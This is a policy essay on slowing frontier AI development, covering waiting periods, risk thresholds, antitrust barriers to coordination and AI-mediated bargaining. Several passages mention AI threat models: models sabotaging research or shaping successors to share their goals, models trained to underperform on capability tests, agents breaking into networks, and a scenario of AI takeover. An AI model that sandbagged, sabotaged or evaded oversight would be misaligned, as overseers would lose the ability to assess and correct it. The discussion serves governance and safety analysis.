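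A delay reduces danger only if the company uses the time well. Anthropic wanted the extra weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that determine how it operates, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and began moving over 100 more employees to safety projects. These steps are better evidence of caution than the delay itself, because only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started training, and a company whose chips arrived late could present the wait as restraint.

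Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by waiting six weeks while its rivals continued. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that one rival, Google, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

If every developer delayed its next training run by six weeks, their order in the race could stay the same, but a company about to start a run would lose time immediately, while one that had just started would not be affected for months. All of them could also keep gathering data and improving algorithms during the delay, then train a larger model than they had planned.

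Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. This is the easiest limit to check, because anyone can see whether a company has released a model. A pause helps against customers who might use a model for hacking, but the company can still use the model internally, and the Hugging Face attack began with internal use. A long delay could even increase the risk from internal use by widening the gap between what developers have and what the public knows about.

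The burden also isn't equal across companies. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Google, which has a large advertising business, could bear such costs more easily than a company that mainly sells AI.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's main proposal in November was a waiting period. For a set time, a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could be used for other work but not to help improve future models. He described recursive self-improvement as a spectrum that starts with routine uses, such as AI that writes code for filtering data. A complete ban on AI assistance would stop ordinary work that companies have done for years.

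He suggested that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic calls its voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments and that safety and security work is exempt from the wait. Amodei thinks even a short delay is useful because it keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. He compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

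How much a wait slows development depends on how much work continues during it. Suppose a model generation takes 120 days. If all work on the next model stops during the wait, a 14-day wait stretches the generation to 134 days (12% longer), and a 90-day wait to 210 days (75% longer). But researchers would keep working with older models. If not having the new model slows them to a fraction r of their usual speed, a wait of W days adds only W × (1 − r) days.

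| Speed of research during the wait | Effect of a 14-day wait | Effect of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| No work at all | 12% longer | 75% longer |
| Half the usual speed | 6% longer | 38% longer |
| 90% of the usual speed | 1% longer | 8% longer |

The rule's effect therefore grows with how much new models add to research, which is a good property in a limit on recursive self-improvement. AI Futures Project makes this argument for a stricter version, in which the only models companies could use for AI research would be those that finished training at least nine months earlier. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to oppose such a rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

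With a new generation every 120 days, the nine-month rule would keep researchers at least two generations behind the newest model. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get new models before the companies used them for research, whereas a release delay has the opposite effect.

A company could get around a waiting period by releasing a string of small upgrades, none "significantly" better than the last, or by claiming the safety exemption for capability research. It might also have the new model write training data for the next one and argue that this isn't research. Auditors would therefore need to see what a company's models are doing and decide which activities the waiting period covers. AI Futures Project thinks they could do this with some practice, and would drop the safety exemption if companies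 abused it.

A date is easier to check than the rule some scientists proposed in 2024, that no AI should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, found that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear. A manager who approves a thousand changes without understanding them would satisfy the rule as worded. A waiting period has a similar weakness, because nobody has to learn anything about the new model before it ends.

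### Thresholds that need a judge

The last of Amodei's five principles for legislation would block a company from training or deploying a more capable model until its safety and security had improved to match. This targets the danger more directly than any fixed delay, since a company could proceed as soon as it had done the safety work. It also depends far more on who writes and grades the tests, which is the job of evaluators inside the companies.

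Companies have already changed thresholds they set for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety requirements by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude 4 Opus under third-level protections in 2025 without the full definition. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise and that its policy did include capability thresholds for the fourth level. But the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised, and no outsider could enforce the earlier version.

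Legally requiring risk reports wouldn't be enough. thezvi supports a requirement but doesn't know how to specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. A company could also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the skill and searching the company's research records for signs of deception.

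In the long run, that group would prefer to limit risk itself, with several outside assessors estimating the chance that each company will cause an existential catastrophe. Its example limit is 1% per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk independently for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. If the assessors were too optimistic and the real risk was 3% per company per month, the total would be about 81%. It seems doubtful that anyone can yet distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of 3%.

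The group admits that its ceiling is "enormously high" by the standards of aviation, but offers it because it thinks racing at full speed might be worse. In its example, racing carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A risk ceiling is attractive because, unlike a waiting period, it would reward specific precautions. A company could stay under the ceiling by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved, or by choosing a slower training method that made its systems easier to understand.

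### Objections from both sides

Olle Häggström, a longtime critic of the race to superintelligence, estimated how much delay Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would add. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that six generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days. Six 90-day waits would add 540 days, or about a year and a half. Both figures are high estimates because they assume that no progress happens during the waits.

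Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks even the waits proposed for law are "too fast" and wouldn't stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He could well be right. Suppose AI assistance cuts the 120-day generation to 60 days, and a 90-day wait then applies. If older models let research continue at half speed during the wait, the generation takes 60 + 45 = 105 days. The wait removes most of the acceleration, but development is still faster than it was before the AI assistance.

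Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear "safety-washing", in which companies continue dangerous work with official approval. Their position conflicts with their own organisation's long-run preference for risk assessments, though the organisation also warned that badly run assessments could displace limits that are harder to game.

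Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but doubted Anthropic would fight for them. He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted would override some state AI laws and restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. He proposed writing the bill Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly.

Other critics think the plan goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the regulator its single point of failure, because Amodei has ideas for aligning AI but not the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the leading companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) had raised a similar worry about the September essay, since large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily. Amodei's rules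 would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would never be subject to them. The worry still applies to newcomers that reach the frontier, because the rules would take effect just as they became serious competitors.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes licensing frontier models the way regulators license drugs. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that the risks are too varied for one body to handle, that industry and its opponents would both put political pressure on it, and that it would hold too much power. These are strong objections to safety thresholds, where officials judge each model, but much weaker objections to a fixed wait that applies to everyone. An agency that could extend the wait at will would still have some of the power Ball objects to, though a law could reduce the problem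 by setting a maximum extension and making the agency publish its reasons.

The Blaze also points out that OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears of fake news and spam that now look overblown. The episode is a reason to want limits that loosen when the evidence is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about systems that have since broken into other companies' networks.

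### Pacing or a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, supports a ban by comparing the development of superintelligence to the first nuclear test. Some scientists had feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and the test went ahead only after they calculated that this was extremely unlikely, but nobody has done a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

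The ban is difficult in practice because nobody can test whether a model surpasses humans until it exists. Regulators would have to restrict something earlier, such as training runs above a certain size, and that limit would become less effective as algorithms improved unless they kept tightening it. The temporary pause is easier to define. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, though they could still stockpile training data beforehand and make existing models cheaper to run.

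Amodei rejects a stop or pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes companies can build it safely or how he would discover that he was wrong, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would matter for coordination technology because better verification could remove the worry about authoritarian states but would not address the other two reasons.

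Competition with China also limits what one country can achieve alone. AI Futures Project estimates that American developers lead by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying their models and algorithms. A national ban might therefore last about a year before the United States had to choose between lifting it and losing the lead. An international agreement could last much longer. The group's plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040 without trying to prevent it permanently.

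*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) offers some theory behind a limit that can change. It models a firm scaling up a technology that may turn out to be good or dangerous. People learn about the technology both by scaling it up, which can't be undone, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The firm gains more from success, or suffers less from harm, than society does, and it may also know more than the regulator.

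The regulator's best policy in this model is to work out how far it would scale the technology itself in each period, given what it knows, and forbid the firm to go further, while leaving it free to choose any level below that cap. If a firm that is keener than society to scale still holds back, it has probably seen a reason for caution, and the regulator gains from letting it act on that. This policy gives the best guaranteed result across everything the firm might know or want. If the set of technology levels is finite, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

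The cap can stay where it is for as long as the evidence is bad, so a pause is a speed limit of zero. The model doesn't support a ban that stays in force whatever people learn. But it has only one firm, so it leaves out the race, and it assumes that the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes a supporter of pacing who admitted to having "no idea" how to measure a speed limit. The argument for adapting is also weaker if the first clear evidence of danger would be the catastrophe itself. Someone who expects that should prefer to stop until there is a good safety case.

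People who say "pacing" also don't all want the same speed. Ball, who signed the employees' letter, told thezvi's readers that he and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Häggström would hardly consider that a slowdown.

Any American law limiting AI would be hard to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and cites polling in which four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development. But President Trump opposes binding limits, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if all of them voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican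 representatives. Without those votes, the companies would have to agree on a limit among themselves.

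## Letting competitors talk under competition law

A private agreement between AI companies to slow development could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly are agreeing to compete less, and their customers may get worse products as a result. A good reason for the agreement doesn't automatically make it lawful.

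The legal risk weakens coordination even if nobody sues, because companies may avoid conversations that the law allows. Courts also generally won't enforce an illegal contract, so a company that slowed its development under one couldn't sue a rival for breaking it.

### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Almost every contract restrains trade somehow, so courts read the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal in themselves ("per se"), including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

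Suppose two AI companies agree that neither will release a new model before July. If a court treats this as an output restriction, the companies can't defend themselves by showing that they spent the extra months on useful safety work. If the court instead applies the rule of reason, the plaintiffs would have to show that the delay harmed competition, and the companies could defend the delay by pointing to its benefits.

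The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court could well treat a pacing agreement as an output restriction. It says a safety justification is unlikely to protect an agreement whose sole purpose is to restrict production. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also sees a considerable risk of automatic illegality. But he notes that courts sometimes decline to treat an arrangement as automatically illegal when they have little experience with its type, and an AI slowdown would be new to them.

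Even the rule of reason might not help much, because courts applying it count only benefits to competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers, for example, banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it amounted to claiming that competition itself was harmful. One antitrust expert who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably stops agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all.

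AI companies could reply that customers won't buy agents that might break into other people's networks, so a safety agreement makes the market work better. This is a decent argument for a shared test that buyers can use to identify safe models, but a weaker one for a shared slowdown, since a company that takes longer and sells a safer model could win those customers without an agreement.

Another defence is that a restraint serves a lawful joint project. For example, two companies might build a shared test of their models' hacking skill and each promise not to train on the questions. The promise restrains both companies, but the test would be useless without it, so a court would probably allow the promise. If they also promised not to release new models for six months, they would struggle to explain why the test needed that. A bare pacing agreement serves no other project, because its whole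 purpose is to slow down.

The form of a pause also matters. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause similar work. Felstead goes through four versions of their scheme:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little risk because there is no agreement, even if several companies pause at once.
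- The companies sign a contract with each other to pause. This is the riskiest version.
- Each company signs separately with the same outside auditor, and promises to pause if the auditor reports that any company's model has failed. One company's failure would still stop another company's work, but objective tests and an independent auditor would give them a better case for the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause. Obeying it doesn't break antitrust law.

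A promise that depends on rivals' promises is a good way to reassure a wary company, but under competition law it is also excellent evidence of an agreement.

Even if the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decided not to bring an antitrust case, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still could, and private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown made a subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 10 million customers. They would lose $240 million over a year, and the companies would owe $720 million if they lost the case. A 10% chance of losing would mean an expected cost of $72 million, before legal fees.

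### The legal routes

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees the rule of reason to companies that carry out a joint research venture under a contract. If they notify the government of the venture, they can also limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $240 million in the example instead of $720 million. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and shared measurements of how robust models are.

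The Act probably would not cover an agreement to slow down. It excludes agreements that restrict how a member markets or distributes its products, and most limits on a member's own research outside the venture. An agreed release delay would probably fall under the first exclusion and an agreed training delay under the second. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers, have a time limit and are open to review.

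Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they act. The department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. A refusal to say might leave a company worse off than if it had never asked, since it would have drawn attention to its plan without getting any assurance. Felstead suggests this may be why no AI developer had requested a letter when he wrote. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

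General guidance would help more companies at once, but has the same weakness. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, and notes that judges in private cases may find such guidance persuasive. The 2014 guidance doesn't settle whether companies can agree on release dates or the pace of development.

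The two agencies also had broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" for groups with no more than 20% of a market, or for research where at least three independent rivals remained. A pacing agreement works only if nearly all the leading developers join, so it couldn't easily fit either zone, and new guidelines would need a different test to cover one.

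An agency can't waive a law that Congress passed; it can only promise not to enforce it. Informal government support doesn't give companies immunity either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to prop up prices, and the Supreme Court held that this was no defence.

One existing law, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, comes close to a true waiver. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies that help provide for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead leaves this law for future research. It would probably suit a shared effort to protect model weights from foreign spies better than it would a slowdown, and the President would have to want the agreement.

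New legislation could protect companies from private suits as well as from the agencies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did this for information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for AI, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which would let companies exchange "information or assistance" to prevent or reduce the risks of frontier models. That wording clearly covers a warning about a dangerous model, but it is much less clear whether a promise to stop training counts as "assistance", so a bill meant to allow pacing should explicitly cover such promises.

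Almost none of the Chamber's experts wanted Congress to write an exemption. One feared that new technology would make an exemption obsolete and that short-term politics would shape it, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. But guidance that is easy to withdraw is a poor basis for a promise that has to last for years.

A standards body could do a lot within existing law. The research Act guarantees the rule of reason to organisations that develop voluntary standards through an open and balanced process. But the protection covers the organisation rather than the companies that take part, and three leading developers meeting in private might not qualify as such an organisation. One Chamber expert thought that a standards body could handle safety without an exemption, while another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of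 safety. A standard that specified which tests a model should pass, and left each company to decide when its model was ready, would be much easier to distinguish from an agreement to slow down than one that set everyone's release date.

Government limits are the safest route, since companies that obey them aren't agreeing on anything with each other. Companies can also ask for them together. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The difficulty is political, because a government that opposes limits won't set them.

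### The waiver dispute of 2026

In his September essay, Amodei tried to address this difficulty by proposing that the US government mediate safety talks between companies "or at least enable" them. The government wouldn't have to take part, but it would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The waiver might not cover a deal that came out of the talks. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination useful for pacing was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

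David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and by then chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered the next day. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, but to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He said fear of lawsuits over harmful products already gave them good commercial reasons to be careful. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a preference for product liability over a system of government approval.

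Sacks was right that a company can slow down by itself without permission, but that doesn't help a company that would slow only if its rivals did. He also told the two companies he called a duopoly that a simple agreement not to build superintelligence would be the easiest way to avoid it. If they made that agreement with each other, they would be taking the legal risk he told them to stop worrying about. His council advises the President and doesn't enforce antitrust law, so his post wasn't a formal refusal.

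On 14 September, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Business Today, Lehane said the three didn't need a waiver to work together on safety. The companies were also planning an industry standards body, and Altman reportedly told employees that they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead.

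Whether Lehane was right depends on what the companies discussed, and they have said little about it. They could discuss how to test for deception with fairly little legal risk, but not when each company planned to start its next training run.

By October, some AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which went much further than Amodei's narrow waiver, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). This seems to conflict with OpenAI's earlier position, though a company could consistently believe that it needs an exemption to sign a deal but not to start talking.

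### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in federal court in California. They claim the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States and are asking for triple damages and an injunction.

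*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This argument closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

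The plaintiffs' hardest task seems to be proving an agreement. Companies can praise an essay without promising to slow down, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior. Lehane's account of several weeks of joint work is better evidence, but he was describing safety work, and SpaceXAI wasn't one of the three companies he named. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something, which could be difficult because Google alone released four frontier models in the two months after they sued.

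Some of their evidence would set a bad precedent if a court accepted it. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision not to wait as proof of intent. Under that precedent, a company that asked whether a safety plan was legal would be creating evidence against itself, which would give companies a reason not to ask.

The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the subscribers opposed on 27 October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). The judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). That ruling is procedural and doesn't decide whether anyone broke the law.

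The same companies also face a suit for going too fast. In November, four nonprofits asked a California state court to stop them and Meta from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The two cases don't conflict legally, because a company that slowed down under a court order would be following the order, not an agreement with rivals. If the nonprofits won, their case could produce the kind of slowdown least likely to violate antitrust law.

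### Do the companies need an exemption?

Most officials and lawyers who have commented on the waiver think companies can already work together on safety to some extent. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow more cooperation than the dispute suggests. Others doubt that those routes would permit an agreement to slow down.

| Who | View of an exemption | Reason |
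|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ferguson, FTC chair | Suspicious of it | Combined with regulation, it "sure sounds like moat-digging" |
| Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division | Existing law seems sufficient | Developers with a concern can get a meeting with the department |
| Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor under President Biden | Unnecessary | The law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work, and companies can make safe products without coordinating |
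| Lina Khan, former FTC chair | Opposed | Existing laws already deal with dangerous products |
| Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins | Less important than the debate suggests | Existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight |
| Felstead | Narrow changes to the law would help | An agreement to pause could be automatically illegal |
| Holland & Knight | Congress may need to create safe harbours | Existing laws give only partial protection |

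Much of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Kanter and Woodward mostly discuss safety cooperation in general, such as sharing information about threats, while Felstead and Holland & Knight also consider a promise to slow down. Companies may be able to share threat reports today, as Kanter says, and still be unable to safely agree to pause, as Felstead says.

"No exemption is needed" can also mean either that a useful safety agreement would already be legal or that competitors shouldn't be allowed to agree on a slowdown at all. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts held a version of the second view, arguing that the major developers have shown they don't have the right incentives and that government should regulate them in advance.

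The Chamber's experts most often rejected an exemption and welcomed guidance. This approach would work well for shared tests and incident reports, where the main obstacle seems to be uncertainty about the law. The law itself may be the obstacle to an actual slowdown, and guidance wouldn't stop a case like Buist. Guidance may also change with the officials who write it. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the Antitrust Division, which Woodward was still running in September.

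The harshest critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. They propose instead to put a structure around the companies' safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership. A structure is a good idea whatever the companies' motives, since it could keep talks about tests from drifting into release dates. But the legal risk is real even if the companies are exaggerating it, as four subscribers showed within a week of Amodei's essay.

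### What the carmakers did wrong

European regulators have already punished competitors for agreeing on how far to develop a technology. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over systems that clean diesel exhaust. These systems inject a liquid called AdBlue to neutralise nitrogen oxides, and a larger tank lets a car use more of it between refills. For more than five years, Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler exchanged sensitive information and agreed on tank sizes and how much AdBlue a car would typically use. The Commission found that they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but had avoided competing to do so.

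The carmakers' case was the first in which the European Commission found a cartel based only on technical development, with no price fixing, so AI companies can't assume that a deal about engineering is safe. An American waiver wouldn't protect them in Europe.

Unlike the carmakers, who held back a feature that protected the public, AI companies would be holding back capability to keep the public safe. European law also lets companies argue that an agreement's benefits to consumers outweigh its harm to competition, so a well-designed pacing agreement would have a better defence than the carmakers had.

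An AI safety standard could stop companies from competing on safety. If they agreed that each would test a new model for exactly three months, none would have a competitive reason to test for four. Agreeing on a minimum of three months would be less risky, because any company could still compete by testing for longer. Even a minimum would carry some risk, though, because it might delay releases.

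The Commission also told the carmakers which cooperation was acceptable. They could standardise the filler opening of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for AdBlue, and jointly develop dosing software. The nearest equivalents in AI might be a common format for incident reports, agreed standards for evaluators, and shared testing software.

Daimler took part in the cartel but paid no fine, because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission. This is a reason not to pace AI through a secret deal. Each member could escape punishment by reporting the others, and a company that wanted to return to racing would have one more reason to report them.

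### What competitors can discuss

The checklist below summarizes the sources and is not legal advice. The legal risk depends on the details, especially whether companies keep making their own product decisions.

| Legal risk | What companies might discuss or do |
|---|---|
| Low | Share model vulnerabilities, signs of misuse, incident reports and defensive techniques |
| Low | Design safety tests together, or test each other's public models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 |
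| Low | Ask government for binding rules |
| Low | Decide alone to pause, or to admit outside evaluators |
| Medium | Write technical standards that could delay releases or exclude smaller rivals |
| Medium | Give a rival access to unreleased models, which could reveal its plans |
| Medium | Use the same auditor, if confidential information could pass between companies |
| High | Agree on release dates, training delays, compute limits or the pace of research |
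| High | Promise to pause whenever a rival's model fails a test |
| High | Exchange future prices or launch plans |
| High | Set a minimum price to pay for safety work, or divide up customers or markets |

Companies can lower the risk by defining each project narrowly and sharing only the information it needs. Mondaq also recommends setting rules on who can take part and checking whether the project would shut anyone out. These precautions help most with projects in the low and medium rows. They would do little to lower the risk of an agreement on pace, because the restraint is its purpose. Companies that want such an agreement would do better to get legal protection or a government limit before they sign.

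## Finding terms with AI-assisted negotiation

Companies that are legally allowed to negotiate a slowdown still face Fearon's problem of private information, because each gains by exaggerating how much a delay would hurt it. AI mediators and delegates might help them find terms, partly because they can track far more detail than human negotiators have time for.

### From interviews to a proposal

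Forethought sketches an AI facilitator that interviews from 3 to 300 people separately, whenever it suits them. It reads the background documents, maps where people agree and disagree, and follows up with those whose answers seem most likely to change the map. Then it sends everyone a summary with suggested next steps. People approve or object, and the system revises its proposal to get as much support as possible.

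For AI developers, the map might show that six companies all accept outside tests of their models' hacking ability and disagree only about who sees the results. The companies would need 15 conversations to find this out by talking in pairs. The AI facilitator needs six, one with each company, and can hold them all at once.

Bargaining over who gives up what takes more than a map, so Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation adds an AI delegate for each party and a neutral mediator:

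1. Each party gives its delegate the relevant documents and answers questions about its priorities.
2. The delegate works out what its principal (the person or organisation it represents) would accept, and chooses a strategy.
3. The delegates, or the principals themselves, talk privately to the mediator, which doesn't pass on what it hears.
4. The mediator searches for terms that every party would think well of and sends them to the delegates.
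5. Each delegate explains the proposal to its principal, including how hard it would be to get more. The principal accepts, refuses or gives new instructions.

Because security isn't yet good enough for high-stakes negotiations, Forethought suggests practising on small matters, such as the office temperature.

### A bargain over the length of a delay

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have legal permission to agree on a shared delay before their next training runs. Alder wants a short delay but would accept up to eight weeks. Birch needs at least five weeks to find out why its latest model failed a test for deception. Both would accept any delay between five and eight weeks. But in open talks, each company exaggerates its limit to get a better deal, so their stated limits don't overlap.

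| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Says in open talks | Four weeks at most | Seven weeks at least |
| Tells the mediator | Eight weeks at most; its new chips arrive in five weeks | Five weeks at least; its model failed a test for deception |
| Learns from the proposal | Birch will accept six weeks | Alder will accept six weeks |

The mediator proposes six weeks and both say yes. Neither hears the other's limit or the reason for it.

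Even a proposal can reveal a secret. If Alder knew that the mediator always picked the midpoint, it could work out from a proposal of six and a half weeks that Birch's limit was five. A mediator that chose from a few round numbers would reveal less.

Alder's chips create a harder problem. Alder can't start training for another five weeks, so a six-week delay would set it back only one week, while Birch, which could start today, would lose all six. If the mediator keeps this secret, it helps Alder pass off a wait as a concession. If it tells Birch, nobody will confide in it again. The companies could avoid this by agreeing beforehand which facts the mediator must share, and by asking an auditor to confirm when each could have started.

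### Why honesty has a price

Alder also has a reason to lie to the mediator. Under the midpoint rule, claiming a limit of six weeks instead of eight would cut the proposed delay from six and a half weeks to five and a half. The lie would prevent a deal if Birch needed seven weeks, but Alder might think the risk worth taking.

A better bargaining rule can't completely solve this. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller and one buyer bargaining over a single object. Each knows their own value for the object but only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. The two ranges overlap, so neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rule can produce every worthwhile trade if nobody takes part expecting to lose, no outsider adds money, and each side does best by being honest when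 the other is honest. A mediator that meets these conditions must therefore give up some good deals.

More elaborate bargaining, such as several rounds of offers, doesn't help. For any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both sides for their true values, work out how each would have played, and impose the same result. Neither side would gain by lying to the mediator, who would already be exaggerating on its behalf. This is the revelation principle, and it means that a proof about honest reports to a mediator also applies to every other way of bargaining.

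In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The buyer's value is higher half the time, and when it is, the average gap is 1/3. If every worthwhile trade happened, the average gain would be 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The best mechanism trades only when the buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4. That happens 9/32 of the time, with an average gap of 1/2, so the average gain is 9/64, or 84% of 1/6. The mechanism misses the 44% of worthwhile trades that have the smallest gains.

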